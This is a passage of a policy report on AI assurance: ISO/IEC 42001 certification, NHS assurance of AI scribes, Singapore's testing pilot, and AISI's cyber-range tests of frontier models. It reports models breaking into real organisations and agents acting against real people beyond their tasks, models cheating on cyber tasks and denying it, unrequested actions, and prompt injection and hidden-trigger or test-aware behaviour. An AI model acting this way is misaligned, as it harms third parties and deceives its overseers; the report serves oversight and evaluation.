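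Private assurers can certify a frontier developer against ISO/IEC 42001 because the audit requires little of the access and expertise that make frontier testing hard. The auditor needs documents and interviews, which the developer has agreed to provide, but not the model's weights or a helpful-only version. The necessary skills are close to those that certifiers already use for information security. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that the same firms could test the model itself.

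Anthropic seems to see external certification as separate from testing models before release and researching emergent risks. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists the three as different items.

### A certificate and a safety failure

In July 2026, about eighteen months after receiving its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

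This is not evidence that Schellman missed something, because the testing arrangements may have been outside the certificate's scope, the auditors may not have sampled them, or the fault may have arisen after their last visit. A company can also run a sound management system and still make serious mistakes, which is why the standard has a clause on correcting them. If the tests are in scope, the next surveillance audit should check whether Anthropic found the cause and fixed it.

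The incidents do show that a buyer can infer little about a model's behaviour from the certificate. It is based on a management-system audit, which does not examine whether Claude would stay within its limits.

### Where UK accreditation stands

When DSIT published the Roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still running its ISO/IEC 42001 pilot. The first group of seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA, Alcumus ISOQAR and Schellman, was close to finishing, and UKAS reported that another 12 were working through their applications.

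The British standards company BSI was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, although some reports date from January 2026, including BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). LRQA has since gained accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported in March that ISOQAR had as well. UKAS has concluded the pilot and is still taking applications. It is not clear whether Schellman has completed the UK process.

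This may not matter much for Anthropic's British customers. UKAS and ANAB belong to an international arrangement under which accreditors recognise one another's work, and the guide for British organisations treats a certifier with foreign accreditation as a legitimate choice. Certifiers also hold accreditations from several countries. BSI (2026) added ANAB's in March, after obtaining one from the Dutch accreditor.

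UKAS accreditation gives a buyer more reason to trust that a certifier has audited a management system competently, but it does not extend the audit to the model. Because UKAS assesses certifiers partly against ISO/IEC 42006, which deals with their technical competence in AI, it could expect any certifier that audits a frontier developer to send someone who understands dangerous-capability testing. That auditor would be much better at recognising a weak test plan, although the developer would still choose the threshold and run the tests.

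## NHS note-taking software built on models the buyer cannot inspect

A hospital that buys AI software mainly needs to know whether the product works. It cannot learn this from the developer's management-system certificate or from a test of whether the underlying model can break into computers. Ambient scribing tools are a good example because the NHS is adopting them quickly and their mistakes can end up in patients' records. These tools record a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribe it and use a large language model to draft notes or letters.

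AI notetaking tools could save clinicians up to two or three minutes per consultation, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 AI scribes marketed to British clinicians in November 2025.

### From the consultation to the record

TORTUS, note-taking software that clinicians use in British hospitals, GP surgeries and emergency care, is unusually well documented. Its maker, TORTUS AI, took part in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) work out how existing rules apply to medical AI. The company described its system in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

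A speech-to-text engine produces a transcript of the consultation. The clinician can type in extra information, and a filter called the Context Guardrail is meant to catch instructions that would take the model beyond note-taking. The language model then drafts a note. A second filter, the Shell, looks for hallucinations (statements that nothing in the consultation supports) and tries to remove them. The clinician must review the note before saving it.

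Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. The speech engine might transcribe a drug's name incorrectly, or the model might leave the drug out of its summary. Someone with only the finished note often cannot tell which step caused the mistake.

The developer of the language model has its weights and the results of its own safety tests, but it does not know what happened in the consultation, so it cannot tell whether a note is accurate. The software supplier can read its own instructions to the model, the transcript, the first draft and the text that its filters removed. But unless it runs an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, it has only black-box access to the model.

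The NHS trust that runs the hospital has the finished drafts, perhaps the transcripts, and whatever documents the supplier shares. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that the black-box nature of other companies' AI makes privacy risks hard to assess, and that buyers have little control over how an externally hosted model handles their data. The trust has one advantage over the two companies: its clinicians were in the room and know what the patient said.

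### What the national bodies check

In January 2026 NHS England launched a registry of 19 suppliers of these tools, and a July copy of its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30. Suppliers certify themselves and submit evidence, including the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a standard NHS assessment for digital products, and proof of benefit in the kind of NHS setting where they want to sell. NHS England only checks that the evidence is complete. It does not endorse any supplier and leaves all assurance and decisions to the local NHS organisation.

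Suppliers originally also had to register their scribe as a Class I medical device, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers certify these products themselves. For Class IIa and above, they need a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices.

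The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, clarified that many scribes are not medical devices. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review and correct has an administrative purpose, so it falls outside the device rules. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is a medical device. The manufacturer's claims also count. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes work identically, but one is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that NHS England has since revised its guidance to match.

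The Royal College of Physicians objected that these tools do more than transcribe, because they use generative AI to identify, interpret and prioritise information. Summarising does involve all three, and a summary that leaves out a symptom can affect a diagnosis even if the tool never suggests one.

The MHRA's position depends heavily on the clinician's review, but the agency has also found reasons to doubt that this review is reliable. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concluded that people may check an AI system's output less carefully as they get used to it being right, and that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control.

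A Class I registration was only ever the manufacturer's own declaration, so buyers lose less from the change than it first appears. They do lose the legal duties that come with registration, which require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Buyers who want an outside check can still look for a higher classification, and TORTUS advertises its scribe as the first to gain a Class IIa certificate.

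### How a trust can build its own evidence

NHS England issued the first version of its guidance in April 2025 (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025), and the current Version 3 dates from summer 2026. The guidance relies on two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the supplier and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. Both apply whether or not the product is a medical device. Under DCB0160, the trust writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the product is safe enough for a particular use. It also keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong and what the trust is doing about it. A Clinical Safety Officer oversees this work.

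Suppose a trust wants a scribe for its adult outpatient clinics. It first writes down the *intended use*, which is to draft notes and letters from consultations, with a clinician approving each one. This excludes suggesting diagnoses, and it excludes children's clinics until the trust has tested the tool there. The limits need to be explicit because the model can do far more than the trust wants. NHS England warns that clinicians may unintentionally push the tool beyond its intended use by typing instructions to it.

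The trust should ask for the supplier's DCB0129 safety case and then write its own hazard log. The entries below are hypothetical, but most of the hazards come from NHS England's guidance.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's worry about cancer becomes a diagnosis in the note | The model misreads a hypothetical remark | The clinician reviews the draft | A sample of saved notes, compared with what the patient said |
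| The note omits a drug allergy | The speech engine misses it, or the model drops it | The clinician checks the existing allergy record | A separate count of omissions in the sample |
| Notes are less accurate for patients with some accents or a speech disorder | Poor transcription | The clinician writes the note by hand | Separate error rates for these patients |
| The note goes into the wrong patient's record | Staff copy text by hand between systems | A direct link between the scribe and the record system | Trials with invented patients |
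| The tool proposes a treatment that nobody discussed | A clinician's typed instruction, or a hallucination | The supplier's filters, and staff training | Deliberate attempts to provoke it |

NHS England has promised templates for hazard logs and safety cases. In Version 3 it still described them as in development, so many trusts have presumably written their own.

The trust then tests the tool on its own cases, because the supplier's results may not carry over. In TORTUS AI's virtual tests, the Shell cut the share of unsupported text chunks in clinical notes from 2.2% to 0.3%, but in real consultations it cut the share only from 2.9% to 1.3%. The company ran and analysed these tests itself.

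The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. If a note had 20 chunks and errors fell independently, a rate of 1.3% per chunk would mean that about 23% of notes contained at least one unsupported chunk. Most of these might be trivial, and clinicians would correct some of the rest, but a hospital board would get a very different impression from "1.3%" than from "nearly a quarter of notes".

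### How many notes to check

The following calculation is the author's own and uses an invented trust. The trust defines a serious error as one that could change a patient's treatment. Clinicians check a random sample of *n* notes and find no serious errors. The rate of serious errors may still be above zero, since the sample could have missed them by chance.

If the true rate of notes with serious errors is *p*, the chance that all *n* notes are free of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one serious error in more than 95% of such samples. When *p* is small, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

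| Notes checked, with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 200,000 notes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | Up to about 6,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | Up to about 2,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to about 200 |

Finding no serious errors in 300 notes supports a claim that the serious error rate is under 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a claim of under 0.1%. At ten minutes per note, checking the smaller sample takes 50 hours of clinicians' time and checking the larger one takes 500. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

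The calculation assumes that the clinicians who check the notes catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 300 clean notes rises from 1% to 1.25%. It also assumes a random sample, so a trust that checks only enthusiastic volunteers' notes cannot apply the bound to everyone else's. Small groups of patients need particular attention. If only 30 of the 300 notes are for patients with a speech disorder, the bound for that group is about 10%, even though none of their notes contained a serious error.

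Trusts could reach the larger sample by pooling their checks. If ten trusts used the same version of the same scribe in similar clinics and each checked 300 notes, together they would have 3,000. NHS England plans to develop a consistent approach to evaluation, and a research community, AVID, already brings together people who are piloting these tools. But each trust is currently responsible for its own assurance, and most of the evidence it gathers is probably of no use to anyone else.

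### Review and monitoring

NHS England expects clinicians to review every draft before they act on it. If the tool makes a serious error in one draft in 100 and clinicians catch nine in ten of those errors, one saved note in 1,000 contains a serious error. If clinicians become less careful and catch only six in ten, four saved notes in 1,000 do, although the software has not changed. A trust therefore needs to sample both the drafts and the saved notes. The error rate in the drafts measures the tool's accuracy, and the difference between the two rates shows how many errors clinicians are catching.

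A trust could also measure clinicians' attention directly by planting mistakes in practice notes and counting how many they find. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because the clinician has to remember something that is not on the page.

The trust then has to monitor the tool for as long as it is in use. NHS England wants trusts to collect and analyse their own data independently of the manufacturer, without waiting for complaints. The health-service magazine HSJ found that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices had received only five reports about these products in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the HSJ story, experts thought this was too few and that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. The low number is therefore weak evidence that the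 tools are safe, and a trust whose staff report nothing may also be missing problems.

Most hospitals could check 25 random notes a month, which would give them a single sample of 300 a year, provided the product stayed the same.

### When the supplier changes the model

A sample is evidence about the version of the product that produced it. If the supplier replaces the language model in July, the notes from January to June come from a system the trust no longer uses. The new version might well be better, but the trust has almost no evidence about it in the first week and only 150 notes by the end of the year. Even if all 150 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is 2%.

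A trust may not know that a different model is writing its notes, because the screen can look the same. NHS England tells trusts to review any changes in the product's functionality and to cover software updates in the contract, but a new model can make different mistakes without adding any functions. The MHRA found in the Airlock that the behaviour of products built on language models can shift significantly through changes to the model alone.

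Because the buyer cannot inspect the model, contract terms are a large part of the assurance. The supplier should have to name the model and its version, give notice before changing either, and keep the old version available while the trust tests the new one. The same should apply to changes in the supplier's filters and instructions, which can matter as much. Some suppliers will be unable to promise all of this, because model developers retire old versions on their own timetable, but these suppliers could still promise to pass on any notice they receive.

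The best way to test a new version is to run the same consultations through it and the old version and compare the notes. A trust needs recordings to do this, but TORTUS advertises that it stores no patient audio. This protects patients' privacy but means that nobody can replay past consultations. The trust could instead ask some patients for permission to keep a recording, or record staged consultations with actors.

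The contract should also settle who pays when something goes wrong. NHS England warns that the trust may remain liable, because it cannot always delegate its duty of care to patients.

### Private testers in Singapore

A trust that lacks the time or skill to do all of this could hire a private assurer. The best evidence on how this works comes from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 testing firms. About half of all the participants were from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions, including the UK. In the pilot, Advai, the London testing firm, ran test attacks on a tool that helps people check suspected scams.

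Every product had to be live or intended for launch. The testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it, and they had to run technical tests instead of reviewing procedures. Deployers worried most about inaccuracy, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Standard benchmarks were little use for judging whether a bank's chatbot interpreted the bank's documents correctly, so testers mostly wrote questions for each product, simulated unusual situations or attacked the product.

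Most testers had human experts judge some of the answers, and most also used a second language model as a judge because people could not read every answer. Many of them compared the model's judgments with the experts' before relying on the model.

One of the 17 products closely resembles an NHS scribe. Changi General Hospital uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise reports on bowel examinations and recommend when the patient should come back. The consultancy SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports that medical experts had already labelled, which took about 30 hours of the two teams' time. According to the AI Verify Foundation, SoftServe checked separately whether the tool had extracted eight key facts correctly and whether its recommendation was right. It used ordinary computer code for both checks instead of another language model.

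This was useful because the tool sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Testing only the recommendation would have missed those errors, and the same error might have changed the advice for another patient. A British trust could do something similar by checking the transcript and the note separately.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the results confidential. Even if they found no errors, a sample of 100 reports could support only a claim that the error rate was under 3%. SoftServe thought that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and suggested calculating sample sizes the way manufacturers do when they test goods from a production line.

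Other testers were less careful with statistics, so buyers of assurance would benefit from checking testers' calculations. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

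Testers also struggled to find or create suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases. Most used their own software, which was difficult to install inside the deployer's network in the time available. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules limited access to test data, to the instructions that the product gives its model, and sometimes to the product itself. In four cases, testers could not follow what happened between the input and the final answer, so they could not locate the cause of a fault.

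The pilot shows that private firms can test products like these with a modest amount of work. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours. The pilot does not show how reliable the products were or how good the testers were, because the Foundation chose not to ask for the results. Nobody checked whether two firms testing the same product would agree, which is partly why participants wanted common standards and an accreditation scheme. Singapore has continued the work in a standing programme since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

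### Risks that product testing can and cannot find

This kind of testing works well for errors, because the trust can decide what a correct note looks like and count the mistakes. It also works for leaks. A tester in Singapore tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs and its own hidden instructions, and a trust could similarly try to make a scribe reveal another patient's details.

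Testers can also look for manipulation. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. If a scribe draws on a patient's records, a referral letter could contain text telling it to change the list of medicines. A tester can plant such letters and see how the scribe responds. TORTUS AI found that its Context Guardrail worked well in virtual tests with many planted instructions but made little difference in real use, probably because real users seldom attack the system. The guardrail may still be worth having, since a rare attack could do serious harm, but ordinary use would be a poor test of it.

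As with the CV tool, testing the scribe gives no evidence of what other people could do with its underlying model. A trust has little reason to investigate this, because refusing to buy the scribe would not make the model less dangerous.

Concealed behaviour is harder to dismiss, because it could affect the trust's own patients. If a model behaved normally except when a particular phrase appeared, and that phrase came up in one consultation in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 notes would have only a 3% chance of including it. Adding more notes would raise that chance only slowly. A model that could recognise a test and behave better during it would be a bigger problem, because even a large sample could mislead. No published evidence suggests that any scribe has either problem, but product testing would be a poor way to detect them.

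A scribe that only writes drafts can do little harm if clinicians read them carefully, but one that saves its own notes and orders tests, like the agent in one of the MHRA's examples of a medical device, could do much more. A trust that cannot inspect the model therefore has good reason to keep the scribe's permissions narrow, even after a long run of accurate notes, because this limits the harm from a fault the trust has not detected.

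### What a hospital can learn from published model reports

Frontier developers publish reports on their models, and AISI publishes some of its findings, such as those from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. A trust can use these only if it knows which model its scribe uses. Even then, the report may describe a different version, or the supplier may have fine-tuned the model since.

A developer's report can help a trust decide what to test. If the developer says that the model often invents details when it summarises long documents, the trust should include its longest consultations in the sample. If the model is easy to mislead with hidden instructions, the trust should be wary of letting the scribe read incoming letters. If AISI finds that its testers can get round a model's refusals, a hospital should not rely on those refusals alone to prevent misuse of its product.

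Neither kind of report is evidence that the notes are accurate. Even a good result on a general medical benchmark would help only a little, because the speech engine, the supplier's instructions and the filters also affect the note.

Few trusts have staff who could work out what a long technical report on a frontier model means for an outpatient clinic, and it would be wasteful for every trust to try. The 30 suppliers on the registry probably depend on far fewer than 30 models. NHS England could ask each supplier which model it uses. It could then read the developers' reports once and tell every trust which weaknesses to test for.

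## The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview are good evidence of what a frontier tester needs, though they are of little use to a hospital. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI had access to it before deployment. AISI published the results of its tests of the model's hacking ability that month. In May it published results for a newer version and for OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5.

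### What a cyber range is

AISI used two kinds of test. The simpler kind, capture-the-flag exercises, usually tests one skill at a time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real intruder has to use many skills in a row. A *cyber range* is a network of simulated computers on which a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking full control. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to finish it.

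The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. They allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that results improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about as much progress as going from 10 million to 100 million. It found no sign of this levelling off, so a firm that tested the same models with a small token budget would understate what they can do.

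### The results in April and May

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview clearly tended to get further, but the steps are not equally hard, so the averages do not measure how much better it is.

Claude Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A tester who reported only the score could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

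By May AISI had a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A private assurer's April test of Mythos Preview would have been outdated within weeks, even though the model still had the same name.

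The April results came from a simulated network that nobody was defending, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Outside tests can also help show whether a developer is exaggerating. Anthropic had described the model as so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing over $100 million to secure important software. The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence, noted that some people suspected hype because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had not caused a catastrophe. AISI's May results support the first point, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the April version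 of Mythos Preview. The second point is weaker, because the public versions of these models have safeguards and few disasters would be expected in a model's first weeks whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the true completion rate on The Last Ones, calculated from AISI's counts.

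| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the older one, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%. The evidence that the newer checkpoint is better therefore comes partly from Cooling Tower, which the older one had not completed.

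Even the comparison with Opus 4.6 is weak if based only on completed attacks. Three successes against none would occur by chance about one time in five if the models were equally good. AISI's average number of steps completed is better evidence because it also counts progress in the seven attempts that Mythos Preview did not finish.

For some purposes, however, ten attempts are enough. A single success proves that the model can complete the attack. An attacker can also try again, and even if the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. A government deciding whether to warn companies does not need to know whether the true rate is 30% or 50%. A developer whose safety threshold was "completes the attack at least half the time" would need to know, and would need more than ten attempts to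 find out.

### Tests that become too easy

AISI also measures progress with *time horizons*. It estimates how long a human expert would take over each of its narrower cyber tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by almost 6 in a year.

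Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI could not say by how much. The longest task in its test suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest.

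The ranges had the same problem. AISI wanted a network with real protections, and spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Even with so few attempts, the result is fairly conclusive, since 12 successes in 12 imply a true rate above about 74%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

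The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI admitted the range "was solved the first time we used it" and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". There are also reasons to discount the results. The network was small, had no human defenders and had none of the clutter of a real company's systems. A setup error also put the models further inside it than AISI had intended. On the same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any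 hardened organisation.

A private firm selling this kind of testing would have to keep rebuilding its product. AISI spent five months building a range, and on the day AISI first used it, the two newest models' results differed only in how much time and money they needed.

### Evidence about behaviour

The range measures models' abilities, but AISI has also found evidence about how models use them. In July 2026 it tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. In September AISI found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had taken actions nobody had requested.

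These findings matter for alignment because the models went outside the limits of their tasks. They also matter for capability scores, because a model that gets the right answer by cheating may lack the skill the test is supposed to measure. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, which takes a long time when a single attempt contains tens of millions of tokens.

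Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of ability. One completed attack shows that a model can carry it out, but a model that stays within its limits in a hundred tests may still exceed them in ordinary use, where the tasks are different. Tests can also exaggerate how often a model misbehaves. Testers often set up situations in which misbehaviour is tempting, so the model may misbehave much more often in tests than in ordinary use.

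A private firm with a good cyber range could gather similar evidence, provided it could contain the models. AISI itself had trouble containing them, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an August incident in which agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

### What AISI has and who else could have it

The list below covers the main advantages that people have in mind when they say that only a government could do this work.

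| What AISI has | Who controls it | Whether a private firm could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | The government | Only if the government shares it |
| Links to the NCSC and defence laboratories | The government | It could hire people with similar skills, but not obtain the agencies' own knowledge |
| Staff with security clearance | The government, which grants clearance | Yes, with a government sponsor |
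| Cyber ranges | Specialist companies, and testers who build their own | Yes |
| Computing power | Cloud and AI companies | Yes |
| Models with safeguards switched off | The developer | Only with the developer's agreement |
| About £66 million a year | The Treasury | Yes, if a customer or funder would pay |
| No fees from developers | Whoever funds the testing | Yes, if somebody other than the developer pays |

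A British assurance firm could order a cyber range from a supplier AISI has used, which is surprising because the range looks like the most specialised thing AISI has. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped to build AISI's Zero Energy range. SpecterOps also worked on the ranges in AISI's earlier comparison of seven models. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks for designing and building those ranges, and advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that the company will host for a customer.

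The main expense of a cyber range is people rather than computing power. The median cost of a Zero Energy run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, all 23 successful runs together would have cost less than $7,000. Testing that involves extra training of the model would cost more, as would a long series of tests across several subjects.

Secret information probably matters less for cyber security than for weapons. AISI has published a technical report on Zero Energy, which a commercial company helped to build, so the test does not seem to have depended much on secrets. But to judge whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard and which details are difficult to find, and governments have good reasons to keep some of that secret. A private tester could not buy this information, but the government could share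 it, since British defence contractors already employ people with security clearance.

The NCSC consulted on AISI's harder ranges, helped to review the security design of Zero Energy and helped AISI to tighten its own security after the August incident. Private consultants could do most of this work, but they lack the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations defend themselves in practice. Haigh drew on that knowledge when he wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of UK company networks unaided. The range alone could not have supported that statement. Defence laboratories could help similarly with chemical and biological weapons. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

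Governments and private firms need the developer's permission to test a frontier model with its safeguards off, however much money they have. AISI tested both Astra models this way because OpenAI allowed it. AISI is therefore in much the same position as a private firm here, though a developer may be more willing to trust a government body with such a model.

Private assurers do not need a developer's cooperation to test open-weight models. Anyone can download one, and a competent tester can remove much of its safety training. In one AISI comparison, an open-weight model trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Private assurers could therefore develop their methods on models less than a year behind the frontier. This would be good practice for frontier testing, but would not show what the newest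 closed model can do before its release.

AISI's annual budget, reported at about £66 million, is around 15 times the average value added by one of Britain's 84 specialist assurance firms and six times the entire Innovation Fund. The budget covers chemistry, biology, safeguards and many other areas as well as hacking, so a private firm would not need to match it to do one kind of test well.

Irregular, a private firm, has already tested one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of the firm's network attack exercises, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its use in attacks "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular seems to have the expertise, and presumably had OpenAI's cooperation.

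But Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it could break into a hardened network every time. Both may be right, since they used different targets and there is no agreed definition of "hardened". A buyer who read only one report would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was. If public and private testers ran some of the same exercises, they could find out whether their disagreements come from the model or from the test.

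### The argument for keeping the most dangerous tests public

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed argument about how to split auditing work between public and private bodies. The five researchers, from the University of Oxford and the Hertie School in Berlin, studied how nine industries check for safety and compliance, mostly in the United States, and what this implies for AI. They divide an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

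Public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of auditing in aviation. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain the difference mainly by *criticality*. An audit is critical when the possible harm to outsiders is high, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to verify, and the information is sensitive. They also consider how concentrated the industry is, because a public body can audit a few companies more easily than thousands.

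Under their decision procedure, a government first establishes how critical an audit is, and gives priority to the auditor's independence if it is very critical. It then considers who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, expertise and access. Finally, it chooses the type of auditor that fits. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing critical risks when the tests need close access to the model or involve sensitive information. They would leave governance and security audits, as well as simple black-box benchmarks, mostly to a private market under public oversight. Under this scheme, a private certifier can reasonably audit Anthropic's management system, and AISI should be involved in testing Mythos Preview.

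They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including the four that make up criticality, and averaged the scores.

| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accounting | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Finance | 1.5 |
| Cyber security of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cyber security of power grids | 1.86 |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
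| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Cyber security of nuclear power stations | 2.66 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

The last row is the most important. At the low end, advanced AI resembles finance or the power grid, where private auditors or lighter public supervision might be enough. At the high end, it scores above nuclear cyber security. The recommendation therefore depends on how dangerous frontier models are, which the researchers described in 2024 as debated and uncertain. Two years later, AISI's cyber results make the high end more plausible, at least for hacking, but are less informative about the other risks.

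The scores are crude. The researchers measured public concern by counting news search results, and partly measured uncertainty about risk by the length of the relevant international standards. They acknowledge that their method describes how governments audit industries and does not test which arrangements work best, which is a serious gap in the argument. A regulator can formally control every stage of an audit and still depend on the company for most of the evidence. American aviation regulators, for example, have for years let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Congress tightened the rules after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

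Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need. They took the number of staff who oversee other regulated industries and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry, then worth about $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cyber security 1,250 to 2,000. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 20, so "hundreds of staff" is a fair but imprecise reading of the evidence. AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, is at the lower end. The estimates were for a country with America's share of the industry, and Britain might need fewer people if its partners shared the work.

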